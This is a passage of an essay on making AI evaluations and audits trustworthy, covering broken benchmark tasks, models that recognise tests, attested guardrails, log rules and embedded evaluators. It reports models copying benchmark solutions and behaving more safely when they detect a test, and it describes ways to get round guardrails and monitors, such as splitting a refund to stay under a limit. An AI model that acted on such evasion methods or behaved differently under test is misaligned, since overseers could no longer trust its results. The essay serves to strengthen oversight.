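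SWE-bench Pro is a widely used coding benchmark that takes its tasks from real software projects and checks the model's code with automated tests. On its 731 public tasks, the best models' pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of these tasks are broken.

An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks, which OpenAI then had reviewed in two ways. Coding agents investigated each flagged task and a researcher made the final judgement, finding 200 broken (27.4% of the whole set). Separately, five experienced software engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%). Tasks the filter didn't flag didn't get this closer review, so more may be broken.

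The faults can raise or lower scores. Some tests rejected working code because it lacked details that the instructions didn't specify, and some instructions omitted requirements or pointed the model towards the wrong behaviour. Other tests checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass.

A score of 80.3% means passing about 587 tasks, but the engineers' count leaves only 482 sound ones. A model with that score must therefore have passed at least 105 tasks that the engineers considered broken, or at least 56 by the lower count. Weak tests could explain some of these passes, and copying could explain others. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

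OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro, which contains broken tasks. An enclave could have attested to every score on the benchmark, including the exact questions and tests, and those tasks would still have been broken. If an attested record includes the result of each task, rather than only an overall percentage, a rater can drop the broken tasks and recalculate the score.

### Systems that recognise a test

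A sound test with a sensible scoring rule can still mislead if the system behaves differently when it recognises the test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well twelve models could tell tests from real use, using 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest in its family. The researchers asked the models directly, so the results don't show whether models consider the question unprompted or act on the answer.

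A rater can't rely on a model to say when it recognizes a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found that the internal activity of six open-weight models differed between test prompts and ordinary ones, yet at least 93.9% of each model's replies to test prompts gave no sign of awareness. Frontier models can mention it more often. The paper cites an outside evaluator that declined to assess whether a model was misaligned (likely to act against its developers' intentions) because the model stated its awareness too often for the results to be reliable. In June, Anthropic reported that its Sonnet 5 model voiced such awareness significantly more than earlier models.

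The evidence on behaviour is harder to interpret. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (Zhuang and Aranguri, 2026) tested the open-weight model Qwen3-32B on 55 harmful requests, 500 times each. The model refused 34.7% of the time when its reasoning didn't mention a test, 42.6% when its reasoning described the request as a test of its abilities, and 79.8% when its reasoning described the request as a test of its safety. But the study selected the requests that prompted the most talk of tests, and the requests that look most like safety tests may also be the easiest to recognise as harmful.

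The paper also reports the effect of inserting sentences about being tested into reasoning that had none. Compliance rates differed by 21.9 points between two of the phrasings, which suggests that such thoughts can affect behaviour. However, the paper contradicts itself about which phrasings made the model more compliant.

*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on QwQ-32B, another open-weight model. The researchers suppressed 5,000 of the units most closely associated with statements about being tested. The statements almost disappeared, and refusals fell too. But the loss of the statements explained only 4% to 10% of the fall in refusals, while about half came from the units' direct effect on refusal. A model that refuses less after such an intervention was therefore not necessarily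 refusing because it thought it was being tested.

Anthropic faced this ambiguity with Claude Opus 4.6 when it found that suppressing signs of test awareness modestly increased some misaligned behaviour, particularly cooperation with misuse (quoted in thezvi's blog post *Claude Opus 4.6*). Anthropic suggested that the model may behave worse in real use than in tests, or that checking whether a request is a test may be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case it would do the same with real users. On this evidence, test recognition probably inflates some safety results, but nobody can yet reliably estimate how much to subtract from a grade.

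METR writes that it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer undesirable tendencies in tests, because the models might have learned to evade detection. It considers this impossible to check with ordinary tests before release, since checking requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

### Surprise tests and records of ordinary use

One response is to make the test look like ordinary work. The rater of the refund agent could buy kettles under ordinary names after launch and complain about them on unannounced dates, as mystery shoppers do. This also keeps the retailer from preparing. The rater can still register the test in advance by publishing a commitment to its plan and revealing the plan afterwards. But the rater can't safely stage every situation in a live shop, and making enough purchases for a precise score would be expensive.

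Records of ordinary use offer far more cases. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) replay past conversations through a new model to estimate how often it will misbehave after release. They tried this on four of OpenAI's GPT-5-series releases and made the GPT-5.4 predictions before seeing the outcomes. The simulation predicted real rates of misbehaviour better than tests built from deliberately difficult conversations. It was still informative with public chat data, so an outside rater could use it without a company's private logs.

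The replayed conversations also looked much less like tests than OpenAI's usual evaluations did. According to Digital Today, GPT-5.2 recognised the usual evaluations as tests with a probability of 99.72%, compared with 5.12% for simulated conversations. It mistook real conversations for tests with a probability of 5.38%, which a good simulation should match and this one nearly does.

OpenAI has since applied simulation to agents. The OpenAI safety report on GPT-6 Astra describes a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol did. The report also states that test awareness limits what its alignment results can show.

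Replaying an agent's work is harder than replaying a chat. If the new refund agent looks up an order that the old one never checked, the stored record doesn't contain the result, and someone has to simulate the database. Ordinary records can also miss rare events. If a situation that could lead the agent to break the rules arises once in 10,000 conversations, a replay of 3,000 has only about a 26% chance of including it, so deliberately difficult tests are still necessary.

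After launch, the rater usually won't know the right outcome of each conversation, but it can check every refund over £100 in the live records against the approval log. If unapproved refunds are much more common than in the test, the agent may have recognised the test, or real customers may bring harder cases. Attestation rules out a third explanation, that the retailer switched agents.

### A genuine proof of a weak safeguard

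Some developers may want to prove that a safeguard is running rather than prove a test score. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, March 2026) presents a system for this. A guardrail is software that checks an agent's messages or tool calls and blocks those that break its rules. A public program containing the guardrail runs inside an enclave, and the developer then loads its private agent into that program. Each reply comes with an attestation that covers the program's hash and a hash of the user's message and the reply. The user can confirm that this guardrail ran on this reply without learning how the agent works.

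The researchers built this for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. Verification caught every simulated attack: 10 changes to the guardrail's code, 100 to the attestation and 100 to the reply. Generating replies and running guardrails took 25% to 38% longer in the enclave, depending on the task. A typical reply to a chat message took 2.8 seconds instead of 2.1, and producing the attestation added another 0.1 seconds. The rented machine cost 18.5 times as much as a small ordinary one, but still only about $140 a month instead of $8.

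The weakness is in the guardrail. The guardrail used for harmful content, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of the unsafe examples. For the other 46%, a user would have received an unsafe message with a valid proof.

Because the guardrail is public, a dishonest developer can study it privately and adjust the agent until harmful replies get through. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that misleads its users while presenting genuine proofs. An agent that can run commands inside the enclave may also be able to bypass the guardrail, so they suggest letting developers load only text instructions, not code.

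The refund agent could defeat a simple guardrail without any hacking. If the guardrail blocks refunds over £100 that lack a manager's approval, the agent can pay £400 as four refunds of £100. The retailer could still prove that the guardrail checked all four. A rater should therefore test the agent and guardrail together, and the tests should include attempts to get around the rule. The rater should use the attestation only to show that customers get the combination it tested.

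### Does attestation create false confidence?

These cases support an objection to attestation itself. Most customers will never read what a proof covers, and a badge saying "cryptographically verified" may persuade them that an agent is safe when it shows only that some program ran. A proof would then make a weak rating more dangerous, because people would stop doubting it. Jin and colleagues write that nobody should advertise their system as proof of safety.

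Attestation still narrows the dispute to questions outsiders can examine. Without an authentic record, an argument about the refund agent's 92% can stall on whether the retailer edited the log. An authentic record settles that question, so critics can ask how many runs the retailer registered, whether the scoring rule makes sense and whether the guardrail catches split payments. The answers don't depend on the retailer's honesty. SWE-bench Pro shows why outside examination is useful, since anyone could inspect its public tasks and look for the faults that OpenAI found.

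I think the reply to the objection is convincing for the record, but the objection still applies to the badge. A badge that says "this guardrail ran on this reply" is accurate, but one that says "verified safe" is not, even if it cites the same proof. A rater can control this wording by setting terms for how companies quote its grades.

An authentic record is less help in judging a test's quality when the test is secret. The enclave audit by Schnabl and colleagues releases one overall result and keeps the questions hidden, so outsiders can confirm the calculation but can't look for bad questions. A rater that needs secrecy can let a second organisation inspect the questions under confidentiality, then publish the questions and the task-by-task results once it has replaced the questions with new ones. Until then, the public has to trust the rater and that organisation about the quality of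 the test.

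## Who should hold the evidence: law, standards and the rater's own independence

A retailer has little reason to let anyone else keep a record of its refunds unless a customer, a regulator or a law requires it. The European Union's AI Act sets out detailed duties on AI logs but doesn't require an outside party to keep them. Under the Act, the rated system produces the log, and the companies that sell and use that system keep it.

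### Logs under the AI Act

The logging duties cover only systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as sorting job applicants or judging whether a person should get credit, and Annex I covers regulated products such as medical devices. The refund agent probably falls outside both. It could come under Annex III if the retailer also let it decide which customers may pay in instalments.

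Three articles deal with logs:

- Article 12 requires a high-risk system to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its lifetime.
- Article 19 requires the provider, the company that puts the system on the market, to keep those logs for at least six months, as far as it controls them.
- Article 26(6) puts the same duty on the deployer, the company that uses the system.

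Zhao objects that Article 12 requires recording but doesn't specify which records would settle a claim about an agent or who should write them. The other two articles don't fill that gap. If the provider and the retailer each hold a copy, comparing the two will reveal a later change to one of them, but not a £400 refund that the harness left out, because the same harness wrote both.

Six months is also short. If the agent took its test in March and a customer sued in November, the retailer could have deleted the log in September without breaching the Act, though another law might have required the retailer to keep it longer.

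In July 2026 the EU postponed these duties by 16 months for Annex III uses, to 2 December 2027, and by a year for Annex I products, to 2 August 2028.

### Standards still in draft

Two technical standards on AI logging were close to completion in September. Zhao lists the international one, ISO/IEC 24970, at stage 50.20, the start of the final ballot, since 28 August. The European one, prEN 18229-1, was "Under Approval". Zhao did not have access to either text. The European standard could matter more in practice than Article 12, because EU law presumes that a company complies if it follows a standard the Commission has formally recognised for that requirement. If the standard allows a log written only by the provider's software, few companies will pay for a second record.

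The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued two relevant drafts of voluntary guidance in 2026. AI 300-1 offers templates for public documentation of datasets and models but leaves documentation of whole systems to future work, so the templates have no field for the refund agent's approval step, which decides whether a refund goes out. AI 200-2 covers evaluation and warns that benchmarks "often measure proxies contained in datasets".

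An IETF working group's draft on the identity of AI agents, known as AIMS, has the strictest wording on tampering: "Audit records MUST be tamper-evident". But an internet draft creates no legal duty, and a log can meet this requirement even if the retailer's own software writes every entry. AIMS also sets seven minimum fields for an audit record. These include the action requested but not the details that determine its effect, so a record could show that the agent asked for a refund but not whether it was for £40 or £400.

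Zhao wants the guidance to go further by having each deployment name a second writer for every class of consequential action and routinely compare the two records. AIMS already relies on an authorisation server to issue permissions, and that server could be the second writer for approvals. If the retailer runs the server itself, a separate team should control it.

### Laws that send in an auditor

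Lawmakers can also require someone outside the company to examine its records. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028. As proposed in 2025, California's AB 1405 would have AI auditors enrol with a state agency that takes reports of auditor misconduct, and its SB 813 would have the state designate private bodies to certify developers.

In September 2026 six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord is voluntary, so companies have no legal duty to follow it.

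These measures concern who examines the evidence, not who writes it. An annual auditor may arrive eleven months after a refund, and if the harness's log was the only record made at the time, the auditor can't create a second one. An audit law would achieve more if it also required the company to start an outside record, or at least to send checkpoints outside the company, when the audit year begins.

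### When the company can edit the auditor's report

A rater or auditor can also withhold evidence, and the company it examines often has the right to require this. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week pilot at OpenAI last summer. One employee each from METR and Redwood Research, both safety non-profits, could read the company's code and internal documents. They interviewed about a dozen of its staff and gave OpenAI a 61-page report.

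The public received only a broad summary. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information and that the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had redacted. Under these terms, readers can't tell whether a redaction protected sensitive information or weakened a conclusion, although the published summary did include unflattering findings.

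Other METR evaluations had different terms. After METR's evaluation of GPT-5, Sato, a METR staff member, publicly listed the redactions and wrote that none had affected the conclusions. The redacted material included some longer extracts from the model's reasoning. METR's August report on the Hugging Face attack opened with a similar statement, reproduced in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve its post on GPT-5.6 Sol.

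According to a reader's comment on METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR acknowledges in a footnote that a company could leave the risk assessment at any time without the public finding out. If a company with bad results can do that, the published results are biased in the same way as reporting only the best of ten test runs. METR calls for clearer standards on what assessors and the public should get to see.

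Evaluators could make redactions visible with the methods that protect logs. Before the company reviews the report, the evaluator hashes each paragraph together with its own random number, builds a Merkle tree over the hashes and publishes the root. If the company then strikes out a paragraph, the public version shows that paragraph's hash in its place. Readers can recompute the root to confirm that the remaining paragraphs are unchanged, and they can see how many are missing. The hashes don't reveal the missing text, but a court or regulator that later obtains the full report can check that it is the same document. OpenAI would have had to agree to this method in the summer pilot, because it discloses that redactions exist.

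### What embedded evaluators have agreed to since

An embedded evaluator works inside the company for weeks or months instead of testing a finished model from outside. In September, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) called for such evaluators to have the same access as employees. It argued that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

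On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. The terms differ:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, investigating whether models try to subvert their developers' control.
- METR will make two assessments, of alignment and of monitoring, centred on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.
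- Transluce will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, as set out in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish its findings.

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI is the best documented. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which draws on TechCrunch, OpenAI can withhold information because of security risks, intellectual property or technical infeasibility, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo has access only for agreed claims, models and periods. It can suggest employees to talk to, but OpenAI chooses them.

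OpenAI can still ask Apollo to redact material, including the evidence behind a conclusion. The new terms improve on the summer's by letting Apollo explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such permissions "meta-transparency" rights and describes them as essential to the pilot.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes a separate rule for interviews. Apollo can't publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless it establishes the finding independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. Attestation here means that the company confirms a statement, with no hardware involved. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how the lack of attestation limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from an employee's mistake or grudge, but it also gives the company a say over evidence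 from employees who criticize it.

thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Sam Altman's September pledge of evaluators with employee-level access. That seems right for Apollo, since an ordinary employee doesn't need the company to select which colleagues may answer questions.

### Raters paid by the companies they rate

Credit rating agencies have worked with a similar conflict for half a century. Investors used to pay for bond ratings, but Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, S&P's ratings were lower. After S&P switched, its ratings rose to match Moody's, and the increase came in bonds where the conflict of interest was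 greater, such as those with higher expected fees.

The conflict became notorious in the financial crisis. The US inquiry into the crisis found that Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top grade in 2006.

US regulators still let issuers pay credit rating agencies for ratings, but they require the agencies to keep records of how they reach them. Under the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 17g-2, a registered agency must record who determined each rating and who approved it, and keep its working papers and related messages for three years. If a mathematical model was a substantial part of rating an asset-backed security, and the final rating differs materially from the model's, the agency must also record why. In 2024, six agencies agreed to pay more than $49 million in total for failing to preserve staff messages.

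An equivalent rule would suit AI ratings. If a rater's published formula gives the refund agent a B and the rater issues an A, the file should show who changed the grade and why. Because the rater writes this file, it should also send checkpoints of it to an outsider.

Another of the Commission's rules requires whoever arranges a complex security to make the information it gives the hired agency available to other registered agencies, so that they can issue unpaid ratings. An AI developer could likewise give a second rater the same logs and outside records. This would expose a lenient grade sooner than waiting for failures would. Early exposure matters more for AI than for bonds, because bond defaults are public, while a retailer whose AI agent pays the wrong refunds may never tell anyone.

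### Stating how strong the evidence is

A published grade could come with a statement of the evidence behind it. *Auditable Agents* offers a scale for the integrity of a record:

- Level 0 has no protection.
- Level 1 is append-only.
- Level 2 links the entries with hashes.
- Level 3 adds digital signatures that a third party can check.

The scale is easy to apply, but it measures how well a record is protected regardless of who wrote it. A log signed with the retailer's own key reaches level 3, but it is still the retailer's account. The level should therefore appear with the names of the record's writer and whoever holds the checkpoints.

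| Evidence for the refund agent's grade | Integrity level | How it could still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The retailer's word that the agent scored 92% | 0 | The retailer can report any number |
| An append-only log on the retailer's server | 1 | An administrator can replace the whole file |
| A hash-chained log with no outside checkpoint | 2 | The retailer can change an entry and recompute the chain |
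| A log signed by the retailer, with checkpoints held by the rater | 3 | The harness can write false entries or omit true ones |
| The same log, plus the payment company's list | 3, with a second writer | Nothing checks the 12 tasks missing from the list |

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) comes closer to what a buyer needs. It grades an audit from 0 to 3 on each of three questions and takes the lowest grade as the overall grade.

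The first concerns who controls and pays the auditor. Self-review gets 0, a separate organisation paid by the company gets 2, and a separate organisation with enforceable access, appointed and paid by someone other than the company, gets 3.

Another concerns the strongest opponent the evidence can withstand. An agent's own narrative gets 0, while records made inside attested hardware get 3.

The remaining question is whether the auditor and the audited system share components, such as the same family of AI models, that could fail in the same way. This affects raters that use AI models as judges. If n judges make errors with a correlation of ρ between any two, they are worth

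n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine judges from seven model families carried roughly two independent votes, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44. At a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand judges would be worth fewer than two. A program that matches refunds with the payment company's list shares no model with the refund agent, so it avoids the problem.

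They also calculate that a conventional internal audit would find only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. That figure comes from a model with assumed values and no measured audits, so it is a poor guide to how well real audits perform.

A useful addition is a declaration, separate from the grade, of what each record covers: whether the observation finished, which population it came from and what it left out. In one cited set of measurements, the recording tool captured exactly 8,388,608 bytes from each of 74 web addresses, which is the limit at which it stopped reading. A hash of such a record would be valid even if the tool had captured only the beginning of the page.

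A buyer can read the whole statement in ten seconds. For the refund agent, it might be: "The score is 88% to 94%. The rater holds a checkpoint for every 100 entries of the retailer's signed log. The payment company's list covers 188 of 200 tasks. The retailer paid for this rating."

### An auditor in a box

Embedded evaluators eventually go home, and the company can change its systems the next day. The "auditor in a box" proposal would let an outsider keep asking agreed questions without seeing the underlying data. The box is a TEE with an open-weight language model inside. It works like this:

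1. The company and the auditor write a plan that fixes the inputs, every prompt and piece of code, and the outputs that may leave the box. Both sign it.
2. Each side checks the box's attestation and sends in its data encrypted, as in the enclave audit by Schnabl and colleagues.
3. The box runs the plan and releases only the agreed output, which can be a single yes or no.

The auditor of the refund agent could ask every week whether the agent had promised any customer a refund that the policy forbids. The box would process the conversations and return one bit, so this channwould release at most 52 bits a year, and the auditor would never see a customer's name. A language model suits this question because the conversations are free text. A short matching program would be enough to check that every refund over £100 had an approval, provided the payment company sent its list directly to the box.

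Under the proposal, an embedded evaluator first explores the company's systems, works out which questions are worth asking and connects the box to the right data. The evaluator then returns periodically to check that the connection still works and that nothing important bypasses it. Between visits, the weekly answer covers only the data that reaches the box. A retailer could send difficult customers to another system the day after an inspection, so the visits should be unannounced.

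The model will sometimes raise a false alarm. The company can then appeal inside the box, either by correcting the data that caused the alarm or by proposing another question whose answer would show that the alarm was false. For instance, the answer could show that the word that triggered the alarm was a product name.

Deliberate deception is harder to handle because the model is public, so the company can try texts on its own copy until it finds one that makes the model answer "no". The proposal would counter this by picking one of several models at random for each run and letting each side add a private filter for suspicious text. A prototype runs example plans in a real TEE, but anyone can sign in to the demonstration as either party, and no determined opponent has tested it.

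### Secrets, personal data and cost

Companies have good reasons to limit what evaluators see and publish. The prompts that control OpenAI's monitor, or a description of a flaw the company hasn't fixed, would help an agent or an attacker evade it. Those reasons often expire, so an agreement could let a company withhold details of a flaw until it has fixed it, then require publication by a set date, with the evaluator confirming the fix. In the summer pilot, METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes that OpenAI reported.

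AI companies also fear that evaluators will carry secrets to rivals, The Straits Times reports. During the pilot, the evaluators used devices that never left OpenAI's premises, and the company's staff accompanied them on site. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists conflict disclosures and cool-off periods among its protocols for the new agreements. Such limits are reasonable, though a long ban on working for competitors could deter skilled people in a small field.

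To protect customers' data, Zhao recommends that a second record keep only the fields the decision rule needs, with limits on access and storage time. Checking refunds over £100, for example, requires only an order number, an amount, a time and an approval number.

The cost of evidence is hardest on small developers. The software adds little delay. *Auditable Agents* reports that checking each action before it happens and writing a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. But paying people to examine the records can be expensive. If an audit cost £40,000, it would take 0.4% of a year's revenue from a company with sales of £10 million and 20% from one with sales of £200,000. A law that required the strongest evidence from everyone could push the smaller company out of the market.

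Published evidence grades would burden the small developer less. It could sell its agent with a label saying that the grade rests on a signed log and a sample of outside records, and pay for more evidence when a customer asked for it. That may be enough for a shop that issues ten refunds a week, but an insurer pricing a policy on the grade should ask for a second writer.
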